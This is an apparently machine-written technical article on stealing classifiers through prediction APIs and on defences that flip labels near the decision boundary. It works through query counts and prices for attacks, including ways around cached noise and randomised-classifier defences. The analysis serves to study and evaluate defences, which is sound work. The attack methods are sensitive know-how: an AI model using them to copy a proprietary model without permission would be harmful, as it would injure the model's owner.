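# Adding noise near the decision boundary to defend against model extraction

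## How a model is copied through its answers, and why the boundary matters

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen queries. The target is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as an email, a scan or a row of census data and assigns it to one of several classes. Companies often keep a classifier on their own servers and sell access through a prediction API, an interface that accepts an input and returns a prediction. Customers never see the model's parameters, but a customer who sends enough well-chosen inputs can use the predictions to build a second model that behaves much like the first.

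Some proposed defences deliberately return wrong or altered answers, mostly for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Answers to these inputs are often the most useful to a copyist, so the defender adds noise to them and leaves the other answers unchanged, or nearly so. How well this protects the model depends on how the copying works.

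### What the attacker has and wants

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, set out the threat model that later work adopted. An attacker can send any input to the model under attack (the target model) and read the output. The attacker tries to build a close copy (the replica) with as few queries as possible, without knowing the parameters or the training data, but may well know the type of model. The attack depends heavily on what the target model returns. The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence scores, meaning a probability for each class to many decimal places. An interface that returns only the predicted class gives label-only access.

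Attackers can want different things from the same API. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) distinguish stealing a model's parameters or architecture from stealing its behaviour. They divide behaviour theft by goal into accuracy, where the replica should do the task well, and fidelity, where it should agree with the target, including its mistakes. A replica might predict the true labels better than the target does and still be a poor copy of it.

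The simplest motive for copying a model is to stop paying for queries. Another is to use the copy for further attacks. Someone who has copied a spam filter can privately test messages on the copy until one gets through, and this kind of evasion depends on knowing where the boundary between "spam" and "not spam" lies. A copy can also help expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing the faces of all 40 people behind a face-recognition model would take about 800,000 queries to the API, whereas copying the model first and then working on the copy took 41,216.

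Model extraction is still a concern. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on object detectors for self-driving cars, financial risk models and language models, including work that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. These are largely demonstrations by researchers, so they show that extraction is feasible but provide little evidence of how often people do it for gain. Language models also differ from the other targets because free-text output has no single boundary like a classifier's.

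### Solving for a model that returns scores

With scores, copying a simple model is a matter of school algebra. Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, gives an input x with d features the score

p = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant β, so d + 1 numbers in all. Undoing σ turns each score into a linear equation:

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

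An attacker who sends d + 1 linearly independent inputs therefore has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for the exact parameters. Suppose a model with one feature returns a score of 0.018 at x = 0 and 0.881 at x = 1. The right-hand sides of the two equations are about −4 and 2, so β = −4 and w = 6, and the boundary, where w·x + β = 0, is at x = 2/3. Neither query was near 2/3, but when the API returns exact scores, every answer helps locate the boundary, however far the input is from it.

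Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most across their two-class data sets, and the replicas agreed with the targets on every input tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so a model that was expensive to train can be very cheap to copy. They also ran the attack on Amazon's live service, against a model of handwritten digits that they had trained in their own account. The attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to fit the replica by gradient descent. Even so, 5,410 queries on average gave more than 99.9% agreement for networks with one hidden layer of 20 units.

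### Searching for the boundary with labels only

The obvious remedy is to withhold the scores. In the one-feature example, the attacker would then learn only that x = 0 belongs to one class and x = 1 to the other, and the boundary could be anywhere between them.

Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how to copy a linear classifier using line search. The attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels, queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose endpoints still have different labels, and repeats.

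Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the label changes from negative to positive at a threshold of 0.637, which the attacker does not know. The attacker queries 0.5 and the model labels it negative, so the threshold is above 0.5. The model labels 0.75 positive, so the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.75. The attacker keeps querying the midpoint of the remaining interval. The next midpoints are 0.625 (negative), 0.6875 (positive) and 0.65625 (positive). Each answer halves the interval, so its length after k queries is 2^(−k). After ten queries the length is 1/1024, and the attacker knows the threshold to within 0.001.

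Learning from random examples takes far more data than binary search. With n random points, the nearest labelled example on either side of the threshold is typically about 1/n away, so a precision of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use this one-dimensional case to state the general contrast between the two methods. The number of queries needed to reach an error of ε grows like log(1/ε) for binary search and roughly like 1/ε for random sampling. Going from an error of 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about four more queries with binary search and about 9,000 more examples with random sampling.

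In the worked search, every query from the sixth onwards lies within 0.005 of the threshold, while only about ten of 1,000 random points would. The efficient attacker makes half of its queries in a strip that covers one per cent of the input space, and a defender hopes to exploit that concentration. The search also depends on every answer being right, since one false label sends it into the wrong half of the remaining interval.

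With more features, the attacker repeats the search along different segments. Each search ends at a point where w·x + β is close to zero, and enough of these points determine the plane. Labels cannot determine more than that. Doubling both w and β leaves every label unchanged, so the steepness of the scores stays hidden. For the models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, the attack by Lowd and Meek took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving equations required. That is still little deterrent, since 2,050 queries cost about 20 cents at the price Amazon then charged, $0.0001 per prediction.

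A curved boundary has no such tidy solution, and Lowd and Meek's method does not cover models with more than two classes. There the attacker collects labelled points and trains a replica on them. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the points, using the linear models as a test bed:

- uniformly at random;
- by line search, so that they cluster at the target's boundary;
- in rounds, each time asking about the points on which the current replica is least certain.

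Both methods that search for the boundary clearly beat random choice. The method that works in rounds did best of the three, reaching over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. It differs slightly from a line search because it probes the replica's boundary, which approaches the target's only as the replica improves.

Choosing examples this way is an old technique in machine learning called active learning, which is meant to reduce the work of human annotators. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that an extraction attack is active learning with the API as the annotator. Any active-learning algorithm that can generate its own inputs is therefore also an extraction attack, and it needs the same number of queries. Using one such algorithm and only the API's labels, they extracted most linear classifiers for nine cents' worth of Amazon queries. Withholding scores thus raises the price of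 extraction, but the price stays low, and a defender who wants more protection has to alter the labels.

### The defenders' premise

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed changing a model's answers only near the decision boundary. They define a boundary zone as the set of inputs within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary. Their defence returns the wrong class with probability ρ for inputs in this zone and the model's own answer for all others. The case for this is that most extraction attacks depend on finely tuned queries near the boundary, while most queries from ordinary users lie far from it.

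Both claims are plausible, but neither is self-evident. The experiments with linear models support the first in that attackers who seek the boundary need fewer queries, but the experiments don't show that an attacker must seek it. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, goes further and treats boundary probing as a "necessary condition" of high-quality extraction. Yet it also acknowledges that technically any queries can serve, and some attacks on image classifiers don't probe the boundary at all. Random sampling can also copy the model eventually, but it takes more queries. If noise near the boundary merely pushes attackers towards such methods, its only benefit is the extra queries they have to make.

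The claim about users depends on how many of their queries fall in the zone. If that share is z, the defence changes on average a share z·ρ of all their answers. With ρ at one half, which makes every answer in the zone a coin toss, the defence changes 2.5% of users' answers when z is 5%, and 20% when z is 40%. The value of z depends on the data and on the width of the zone, and a wider zone hides the boundary better but affects more users. Borderline loan applications and ambiguous scans are likely to sit near the boundary, and these may be the very cases for which users wanted a second opinion. The premise is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check for each kind of model and each kind of attacker.

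### Measuring the damage on both sides

Checking it takes a measure of how good the replica is, one of what users lose, and one of what the attacker pays. Zheng and colleagues define the first two by formula. The extraction rate R is the share of inputs in an evaluation set on which the replica f′ and the undefended target f predict the same class:

R = (number of inputs x with f(x) = f′(x)) / (number of inputs).

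Utility U is the share of users' queries for which the defence returns the model's own prediction unchanged. The paper's text describes U as the share of answers flipped, but its formula and results use the share not flipped. U does not measure whether the model's predictions were correct.

An extraction rate means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree that classified spam, the replica from one of their attacks agreed with it on 100% of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space but on only 87.2% of realistic test emails. For a tree trained on a survey about steak, agreement was higher on test data (92.5%) than on uniform inputs (86.4%). In the longer version of their work, Zheng and colleagues compute the extraction rate for the line-search attack on uniform points but utility on test data. The two figures therefore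 describe different populations of inputs, and a loss in one can't be weighed directly against a loss in the other. Extraction rates also need to be compared with chance, since a replica that guesses at random between two equally common classes already scores 50%.

Query cost is the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a stated accuracy, or the price of those queries. Measuring agreement at only one query budget does not show whether a defence stops the attacker or just delays them. If a defence holds the replica to 90% agreement after 5,000 queries, the attacker may never improve on that, or may only need more queries, such as 50,000.

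How long the defence delays an attacker depends a good deal on whether the defender stores past answers. If the defender draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and take the majority answer, which will be the true label so long as the flip probability is below one half. With cached noise, the defender draws the noise once and stores it, so a repeated query always gets the same reply. Zheng and colleagues cache the noisy answers in their defence for this reason. According to the survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), later researchers built an extraction attack against which the defence gives no protection without the cache. All customers have to share one cache, or an attacker could get new draws for the same input by opening several accounts. If the cache matches only exact inputs, as a plain lookup does,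 a query shifted by a thousandth counts as new and gets its own draw.

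## What noisy answers do to the search for a boundary

One false answer is enough to make a plain line search miss the boundary. An attacker who expects false answers has to search differently, and the number of extra queries this takes depends on how the flip probability changes as queries approach the boundary.

In the earlier example, the attacker searches between 0 and 1 for a threshold at 0.637, to within 0.001. If test inputs are spread evenly across the interval, an error of 0.001 means that the replica disagrees with the target on 0.1% of them. We assume for now that the defender draws fresh noise for each query.

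### A constant flip probability

Suppose that each answer is wrong with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. The attacker can repeat each query r times and take the majority answer. On average ρr of the answers will be wrong, and the majority misleads only if the number of wrong answers reaches r/2, which is (1/2 − ρ)r more than the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent draws strays from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than

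exp(−2r(1/2 − ρ)²).

Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for r gives the number of repeats:

r = ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − ρ)²).

A precision of 0.001 takes ten halvings. If the whole search may fail with probability 1%, each halving may fail with probability 0.1%. The formula then gives 22 repeats per halving at ρ = 0.1, or 220 queries in all, and 346 repeats per halving at ρ = 0.4, or 3,460 queries. The formula overestimates how many repeats are needed, especially when there is little noise. At ρ = 0.1, an exact calculation shows that nine repeats per halving are enough.

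Repeating each query and taking the majority answer wastes information, because a vote of 22 to 0 is treated the same as a vote of 12 to 10. A better method keeps a probability distribution over the threshold's location, updates it after each answer, and always queries the median. For example, with ρ = 0.1, an attacker who starts with a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 first queries 0.5. If the answer is negative, the attacker is now 90% confident that the threshold is above 0.5, and the median moves to 0.722.

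Suppose the answer at 0.722 is wrong. The probability the attacker assigns to the interval between 0.5 and 0.722, which contains the true threshold, then falls from 40% to 8%. A plain line search would have ruled that interval out permanently. Here, after three correct answers at 0.846, 0.777 and 0.739, the attacker's next query is back inside it, at 0.683.

Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, devised a version of this search with a provable guarantee. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give its average cost. To find the right one of N equal cells with failure probability δ, the attacker needs about

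(log₂N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − ρ)/ρ)) / (1 − H(ρ))

queries, where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the entropy of a single flip. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, explain the main terms. Picking out one of N positions takes log₂N bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability ρ supplies about 1 − H(ρ) bits. That is 0.53 bits at ρ = 0.1 and only 0.029 bits at ρ = 0.4. Their own algorithm has a slightly different bound, with a constant 3 in place of the last term in the bracket.

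These formulas give the following query counts for a search that succeeds 99% of the time:

| Flip probability ρ | Repetition, 10 halvings (error 0.001) | Belief search, same precision | Repetition, 14 halvings (error 0.00006) | Belief search, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 37 | 322 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 3,460 | 593 | 5,082 | 731 |

Noise of this kind multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs by a constant. That number still grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and one more decimal place takes the belief search about 6 extra queries at ρ = 0.1 and 114 at ρ = 0.4. Noise on all inputs also greatly reduces accuracy for users, who get the wrong label two times in five at ρ = 0.4. Flipping labels only in a boundary zone spares most users, but the attacker then reaches the zone without getting any false answers and needs the additional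 queries only for the remaining precision.

The belief search as described requires knowing ρ. Karp and Kleinberg removed this requirement in *Noisy binary search and its applications* (2007). They assumed only that the probability of a positive answer never falls as the input increases, and searched for the point where it crosses a chosen value. If that probability always differs from the chosen value by at least g, binary search with repetition requires on the order of log N · log log N / g² queries. Their algorithms require on the order of log N / g², which is optimal up to a constant factor.

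In practice that constant matters more than the saving. Gretta and Price estimate that both algorithms need more queries than plain repetition until N exceeds roughly 10 to the power 10¹¹. Their own algorithm improves on repetition at realistic sizes, using 2.3 times fewer queries for a billion positions and a gap of 0.1. So an attacker who doesn't know the noise level loses fairly little efficiency by repeating each query.

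### Noise that rises to one half at the boundary

The defender can do much better by making the noise worst exactly where the attacker needs precision. Suppose that the flip probability is one half at the threshold itself and falls off on either side, so that at distance u it equals

1/2 − c·u^(κ−1).

The exponent κ comes from Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* and describes how quickly answers become reliable with distance from the boundary. At κ = 1 the flip probability is constant, as in the previous case. At κ = 2 it falls linearly with distance, and for larger κ it stays close to one half over a wider region around the boundary.

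With κ = 2 and c = 5, the flip probability falls to zero at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold. An input at a distance of 0.001 gets the wrong label with probability 0.495. By the majority-vote formula, it takes about 92,000 repeated queries to learn with 99% confidence which side of the threshold it is on. At a distance of 0.0001, it takes about 9.2 million. Each extra decimal place multiplies the number of queries by 100, whereas under constant noise it added a handful of queries, or at most a hundred or so.

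The same formula gives the general rule. An answer at distance u from the threshold is right slightly more often than wrong, by a margin proportional to u^(κ−1), and the number of repeats needed grows with one over the square of that margin. To locate the threshold to within ε, the attacker has to determine the right answer for inputs about ε away from it, so the number of queries grows like 1/ε^(2κ−2). Castro and Nowak prove that no active learner can improve on this rate in general. They compare two possible thresholds a distance t apart and show that one answer, wherever the learner asks, provides at most about t^(2κ−2) of information for telling them apart, so the learner needs about 1/t^(2κ−2) answers.

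A passive learner, which draws inputs at random, needs more queries by another factor of 1/ε, because only a fraction of about ε of its inputs falls close enough to the threshold to help. At κ = 2, halving the error takes four times as many queries for an active learner and eight times as many for a passive one. As κ grows, the two rates get closer because answers near the boundary become too uninformative to guide an active search.

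The extraction rate counts every disagreement in full, so the relevant quantity is the error in the threshold's position. At κ = 2, Castro and Nowak's proofs show this error shrinking like 1/n^(1/2) for active learning and 1/n^(1/3) for passive learning, where n is the number of queries. Their headline rates of 1/n and 1/n^(2/3) look better for the attacker because they measure excess risk, which gives little weight to mistakes where the noisy labels are close to a coin toss.

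Shifting each input by a small random amount before classifying it produces noise of this shape. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice because measurement errors in the inputs have the same effect. *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) finds that, with random shifts of width σ, the active learner's error after n queries shrinks in proportion to σ/√n once σ exceeds the precision sought. With σ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 would take about 10,000 queries, up to a constant factor.

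These lower bounds apply to a learner who must handle any noise curve of the given type, including lopsided ones. An attacker who knows the defender's exact curve has an easier task, because shifting that curve sideways changes the answers wherever it slopes, even well away from the boundary. If the known curve is smooth, the attacker needs about 1/ε² queries, even when κ is greater than 2. Making the noise curve flatter around the boundary therefore gives the defender little extra protection against an attacker who knows the curve.

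Noise that peaks at the boundary does users fairly little harm. With the straight-line curve, the defence flips a quarter of the answers in the zone on average, while a coin toss throughout the zone would flip half.

### A coin toss throughout the zone

Setting the flip probability to exactly one half everywhere within a distance Δ of the boundary hides the true labels in that zone, but the attacker doesn't need them to find the boundary. An answer from inside the zone is positive half of the time whichever side the input is on, so no number of repeats will reveal the true label.

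Let Δ be 0.05, so the zone runs from 0.587 to 0.687. Below the zone every answer is negative, inside it half are positive, and above it all are positive. The probability of a positive answer thus jumps from 0 to 1/2 at one edge and from 1/2 to 1 at the other. Karp and Kleinberg's search can look for any target probability, so an attacker can aim for 1/4 to find the lower edge and 3/4 to find the upper one. The boundary lies halfway between the edges:

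(0.587 + 0.687)/2 = 0.637.

Karp and Kleinberg do not discuss classifiers or defences, and this use of their method is a new derivation, not a published result.

In a cruder procedure, the attacker tests whether an input lies below the zone by querying it 11 times and concluding that it does if every answer is negative. An input inside the zone passes this test with probability 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. Finding each edge to within 0.001 takes ten halvings, so the attacker needs 20 tests, which is at most 220 queries with a total failure probability of about 1%. Repetition needed the same 220 queries against a constant flip probability of 0.1, so raising the noise to its maximum inside a sharply bounded zone has not made the boundary harder to find.

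The same method helps against weaker noise in a zone. At ρ = 0.4, 15 repeats per test suffice, and finding both edges takes at most 300 queries, whereas the belief search needs 593 when this noise applies everywhere. Even with the straight-line curve, an attacker can locate the zone's edge if the flip probability reaches exactly zero there, because a single false answer proves that the input is inside the zone. With the curve used above, an attacker could find both edges to within about 0.002 using some 30,000 queries, and an extra decimal place would multiply this number by about ten instead of 100. A curve that falls gradually without reaching zero has no such edge.

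The midpoint argument rests on several assumptions:

- The zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary. If it extends 0.05 on one side and 0.07 on the other, the midpoint is off by 0.01.
- The boundary is flat, or nearly flat on the scale of the zone.
- The zone lies wholly within the range of valid inputs, and no other boundary passes close by.
- The attacker can get independent draws of the noise.

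Curvature adds little error to the midpoint. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1, Δ is 0.05, and the attacker searches along a line that passes 0.6 from the centre. On that line, the true boundary is 0.8 from the point nearest the centre, and the midpoint of the two zone edges is at 0.7991. The error shrinks with the square of Δ, so a narrower zone makes the midpoint more accurate.

A lopsided zone would be a better defence, particularly if the defender varied the two widths from place to place and kept them secret. Its protection would still be limited, because a replica that places its threshold anywhere inside the zone agrees with the target on every input outside it. If 5% of test inputs fall in the zone, an attacker who has found only the zone's edges has an extraction rate of at least 95%.

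### When the defender caches the noise

All of these searches need several independent answers about the same place, and repeating a query does not provide them when the noise is cached. Theorists call such noise persistent. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) models it as a function that fixes, for each possible input, whether the answer is correct or incorrect.

But the function sets the noise separately for each input, so instead of querying 0.6 a total of 346 times, the attacker can query 346 inputs spaced a billionth apart. These span less than a millionth of the interval, so they all have the same true label unless the threshold happens to fall among them, and each gets its own draw of the noise. The majority-vote formula still applies, with the same number of queries. The belief search hardly needs this adjustment, since the point that splits the belief in half moves after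 every answer.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*. They place a new item in an ordered list when each comparison has a fixed chance of being wrong and repeating a comparison always gives the same result. Instead of repeating a comparison, their algorithm compares the new item with a nearby item in the list. For any constant error rate below one half, the algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to log m to place the item within a constant multiple of ln m positions of its true place in a correctly ordered list of m items.

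For the attacker, the list is a grid of inputs and the new item is the threshold. With a million grid points, ln m is about 14. If the constant were 50, the error would be 700 positions, or 0.0007 of the interval, and a finer grid would reduce it further with little extra work.

Persistent noise does limit how precisely an attacker can locate the boundary when inputs are coarse. Geissmann and colleagues show that nobody can sort a list perfectly under such noise, and an attacker faces a similar obstacle if the only feature is, say, age in whole years. Only about a hundred queries are possible, and repeating one returns the same cached answer, so the attacker may never be able to narrow the boundary to less than a range of several years. A defender can impose the same limit on continuous inputs by rounding them first and deciding once for each rounded value whether to flip the answer, so that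 neighbouring inputs share the same noise. The average share of flipped answers stays the same, but the errors come in patches, and a user whose inputs all fall into one patch consistently gets wrong labels.

### More than one feature

With d features and a flat boundary, the attacker needs d one-dimensional searches along different segments to locate the plane. Suppose there are 20 features and the attacker wants a 99% chance that all 20 searches succeed, each to a precision of 0.001 along its segment. The formula for the belief search gives about 900 queries at ρ = 0.1 and 14,800 at ρ = 0.4, compared with 200 without noise. Caching is even less of an obstacle here, because the attacker can move an input along the boundary without changing its distance from it, and so can find many neighbours with separate noise even if the defender rounds every feature.

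*Improved Algorithms for Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Massart and Tsybakov Noise* (Zhang and Li, 2021) confirms that this scaling holds more generally. In its setting, the boundary is flat and passes through the origin, and the flip probability can vary from input to input as long as it never exceeds some η below one half. The algorithm needs about d/(1 − 2η)² labels, times a power of log(1/ε), which is close to the theoretical minimum. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is the same as the majority-vote penalty, and it is 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4. For noise that rises to one half at the boundary, the paper guarantees an improvement over passive learning only for two subfamilies of noise conditions.

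The midpoint argument also holds when a segment crosses the flat zone at an angle. The stretches on both sides of the boundary are longer but still equal, so the midpoint still lies on the plane. The attacker can skip most of the midpoints because each edge of the zone is parallel to the boundary. Twenty points on one edge fix the direction of the plane, and a single point on the other edge fixes its position. This requires 21 edge searches of ten halvings each. With 15 repeats per test, they take at most 3,150 queries and succeed with 99% probability.

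Curved boundaries take many queries to copy even without rising noise, because a few points no longer determine them. Castro and Nowak search along a grid of parallel lines and join the results with smooth pieces. If the boundary is a smooth surface in three dimensions (one with two well-behaved derivatives), the number of queries needed under constant noise grows like 1/ε for an active learner and 1/ε² for a passive one. With rising noise at κ = 2, these rates become 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴. In both cases, an attacker who searches for the boundary needs fewer queries by a factor of 1/ε, a far smaller advantage than the exponential one that active search has on a line with constant noise.

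## Linear classifiers: uniform flips and randomised boundaries

Experiments on linear classifiers provide query counts and prices to compare with these rates. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted such classifiers with no defence, with the same flip probability on every answer, and with noise that grows towards the boundary. Their attacker sees only labels but can construct any input, a setting that learning theorists call query synthesis.

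The targets came from public data sets, including ones on wine, breast cancer, incomes and handwritten digits. The researchers ran the classifiers on their own server and priced queries at Amazon's rate of $0.0001 each. Each classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a weight vector of length 1, so the boundary is a plane through the origin. The researchers measured success by the geometric error, the distance between the replica's weight vector and the target's.

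A geometric error of ε means that the replica's boundary is tilted about ε radians from the target's. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the two models disagree on about ε/π of them. An error of 0.1 gives about 97% agreement, and an error of 0.0001 gives about 99.997%. Real inputs are not spread evenly, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that the geometric error is often a poor guide to errors on real data.

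### Nine cents undefended, $3.65 with uniform flips

They attacked undefended models with a method called version space approximation. The version space is the set of all weight vectors that fit the answers so far. At each step the algorithm approximates this set and constructs an input whose label will shrink it quickly. The digits classifier, with 64 features, was the largest they tried. Copying it to an error of 0.0001 took 900 queries, or $0.09, and copying the breast cancer classifier took 400. The last tenfold reduction in error took only 200 of the queries for digits and 100 of those for breast cancer.

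Suppose the defender flips each answer with probability 0.4. By the majority-vote formula, an attacker who repeats each of the 900 queries 571 times has a 99% chance of recovering all 900 correct answers. The roughly 514,000 queries would cost about $51.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did much better with an algorithm from *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016). The algorithm starts with two features. In their plane, the boundary is a line through the origin, and a noise-tolerant search much like the belief search finds the line's angle. The algorithm then merges the two features into one, weighted according to that angle, pairs the result with a third feature, and so on. With 64 features, this takes 63 searches.

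The attack on the digits classifier took 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to reach the same error of 0.0001. That is 580 queries per search, roughly what the belief-search formula predicts for a single threshold at this noise level. The attack cost 40 times as much as it did without the defense, but the increase was only $3.56. Nearly all of that increase comes from flipping two answers in five, because without noise this algorithm needs only about 720 queries to reach an error of 0.01 on the same data. The algorithm has to know the flip probability in advance.

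With more than two classes, the flip probability can exceed one half without protecting the model. If a ten-class model returns a wrong class 60% of the time, spread evenly over the other nine, the true class is still the most frequent answer, at 40%, while each wrong class makes up less than 7%.

### Drawing a new classifier for every query

Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, proposed a defence that concentrates noise near the boundary without defining a zone around it. The defender learns a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution of weight vectors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For each query, the defender draws a new w from this distribution and returns the sign of w·x.

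The score w·x then varies around μ·x with variance xᵀΣx, so the chance that an answer differs from the mean classifier's is

Φ(−|μ·x| / √(xᵀΣx)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the simplest case, where the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and let σ be 0.1. For inputs of length 1, the flip probability is 50% on the mean classifier's boundary, 31% at a distance of 0.05, 16% at 0.1 and 2% at 0.2. At 0.3 it is about one in a thousand.

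The defender chooses Σ to make the drawn classifiers accurate and as different from one another as possible, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in their survey of defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues turned this into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently, with a setting that controls how close together the draws are.

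The formula above shows what accuracy demands of Σ. A drawn classifier gets a training example x with label y = ±1 right with probability Φ(y μ·x / √(xᵀΣx)). To make this at least 95%, the defender needs

y μ·x ≥ 1.645 √(xᵀΣx).

This restricts the noise only in directions where the training examples extend. Suppose two features record a person's height, one in centimetres and one in inches. Real inputs never combine a tall height in one with a short height in the other, so the defender can add a lot of noise to the difference between the classifier's weights for the two features, and customers will hardly notice. An attacker who invents inputs at random will often send such combinations and get nearly random answers.

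Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran active-learning attacks on 15 data sets. The attacker's geometric error was typically ten times as large as when the defender used one fixed classifier, with or without independent noise on its scores. They also found no notable loss of accuracy, but accuracy here means agreement with the true labels. A classifier is often wrong near its boundary, so flips there reduce accuracy only slightly. If the mean classifier is right on 60% of borderline cases and the defence flips 40% of its answers to them, accuracy on those cases falls only from 60% to 52%, because some flips correct a mistake. Utility on the same cases falls to 60%. A customer who sends the same borderline case twice may also get two different answers.

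### Why the active attacks failed and averaging succeeded

The active algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried could not recover a model protected by this defence. These algorithms generate inputs very close to the boundary, where the randomly drawn weight vectors split almost evenly between the two labels. The researchers classified each of these inputs with 1,000 drawn weight vectors and found an average flip probability close to one half, sometimes slightly above it. They concluded that majority voting would fail, because the attacker can't tell which inputs have a flip probability above one half.

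When a classifier is drawn from a normal distribution centred on μ, the probability that its label differs from the mean classifier's is never above one half. Measured flip probabilities above one half must come from sampling error or from a difference between μ and the separately trained reference classifier. A majority vote over repeated queries can in principle recover the mean classifier's label, but with σ = 0.1, an input at a distance of 0.001 from the boundary needs about 145,000 queries for 99% confidence.

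Near the boundary this noise is the straight-line case, κ = 2, for which every active learner needs a number of queries that grows like 1/ε². The algorithms that failed were designed for a flip probability that stays below one half by a fixed amount. Their failure shows that active search loses its exponential advantage here, but not that it is useless.

The attack that succeeded is simpler. The attacker draws m inputs of length 1, uniformly at random from all directions, collects the labels yᵢ = ±1 and computes the average

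v = (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The direction of v is the estimate of μ. Multiplying each input by its label reverses the inputs labelled negative, so most inputs then point towards the positive side of the boundary. Their components along μ add up, while their components perpendicular to μ point either way equally often and cancel. A wrong label leaves an input pointing towards the negative side, but wrong labels are most common near the boundary, where the component along μ is close to zero. These errors therefore each reduce the total only slightly.

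For this reason, boundary noise harms averaging less than uniform flips do. If σ = 1/√d, boundary noise flips about 25% of the answers to random inputs and shortens the average by about 29%. The attacker then needs roughly twice as many queries. Uniform flips at the same 25% rate halve the average, so the attacker needs four times as many. Caching the answers would not help the defender, because the attacker never repeats an input.

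Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, with equal noise in all directions, the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the attacker sends

(15π)² · d · max(1, dσ̂²) · ln(2d/δ) / ε²

queries, where σ̂ is an upper estimate of the noise and at least 1/√d. If v turns out too short, the estimate was too low. (The paper tells the attacker to reduce it and try again, but its proofs imply raising it.) The constant is very generous. For 64 features and an error of 0.1, the formula asks for at least 134 million queries at 99% confidence. In the experiments, the researchers cut the constant by a factor of 100 or more, and 10,000 queries were enough.

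| Defence | Attack | Geometric error | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Version space approximation (digits) | 0.0001 | 900 | $0.09 |
| Uniform flips, ρ = 0.4 | Dimension-by-dimension search (digits) | 0.0001 | 36,546 | $3.65 |
| New classifier for each query | Averaging | 0.1 | up to 10,000 | up to $1 |
| New classifier for each query | Averaging | 0.001 | about 10 million | about $1,000 |

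The defence makes a precise copy expensive, though a rough one is still cheap. Without a defence, a copy with an error of 0.001 cost between one and seven cents, depending on the data set. With the defence, reducing the error to 0.0001 by averaging would cost about $100,000 at the 1/ε² rate.

An attacker could probably pay less than these prices. After finding the approximate boundary by averaging, they could query close to it and fit the known noise curve to the answers. Nobody appears to have tested this combined attack, but a rough calculation for equal noise in all directions gives about (π/2)d²σ²/ε² queries, compared with (π/2)d(1 + dσ²)/ε² for averaging alone. With dσ² = 0.01, which flips about 3% of the answers to random inputs, the combined attack would need about a hundredth as many queries, and the $1,000 copy would cost about $10.

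### How far "no free lunch" reaches

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest, based on the success of averaging, that there is "no free lunch", meaning that a defender may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. They still call input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defences. Both claims can hold because the defence makes a precise copy much harder to extract, even though it doesn't prevent a rough one.

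Their proof does not cover the defence that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed, because it assumes equal noise in all directions. With unequal noise, the average can converge to the wrong direction. Suppose two features have equal mean weights of 0.71, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the first weight only. The average then converges to a boundary about 5 degrees from the mean classifier's, so the two disagree on 3% of evenly spread inputs, however many queries the attacker makes. In the experiments, averaging reached an error of 0.001, so any such bias must have been small there. An attacker who faced such a bias could look for inputs that get both labels equally often, since these lie on the mean classifier's boundary whatever the covariance of the noise.

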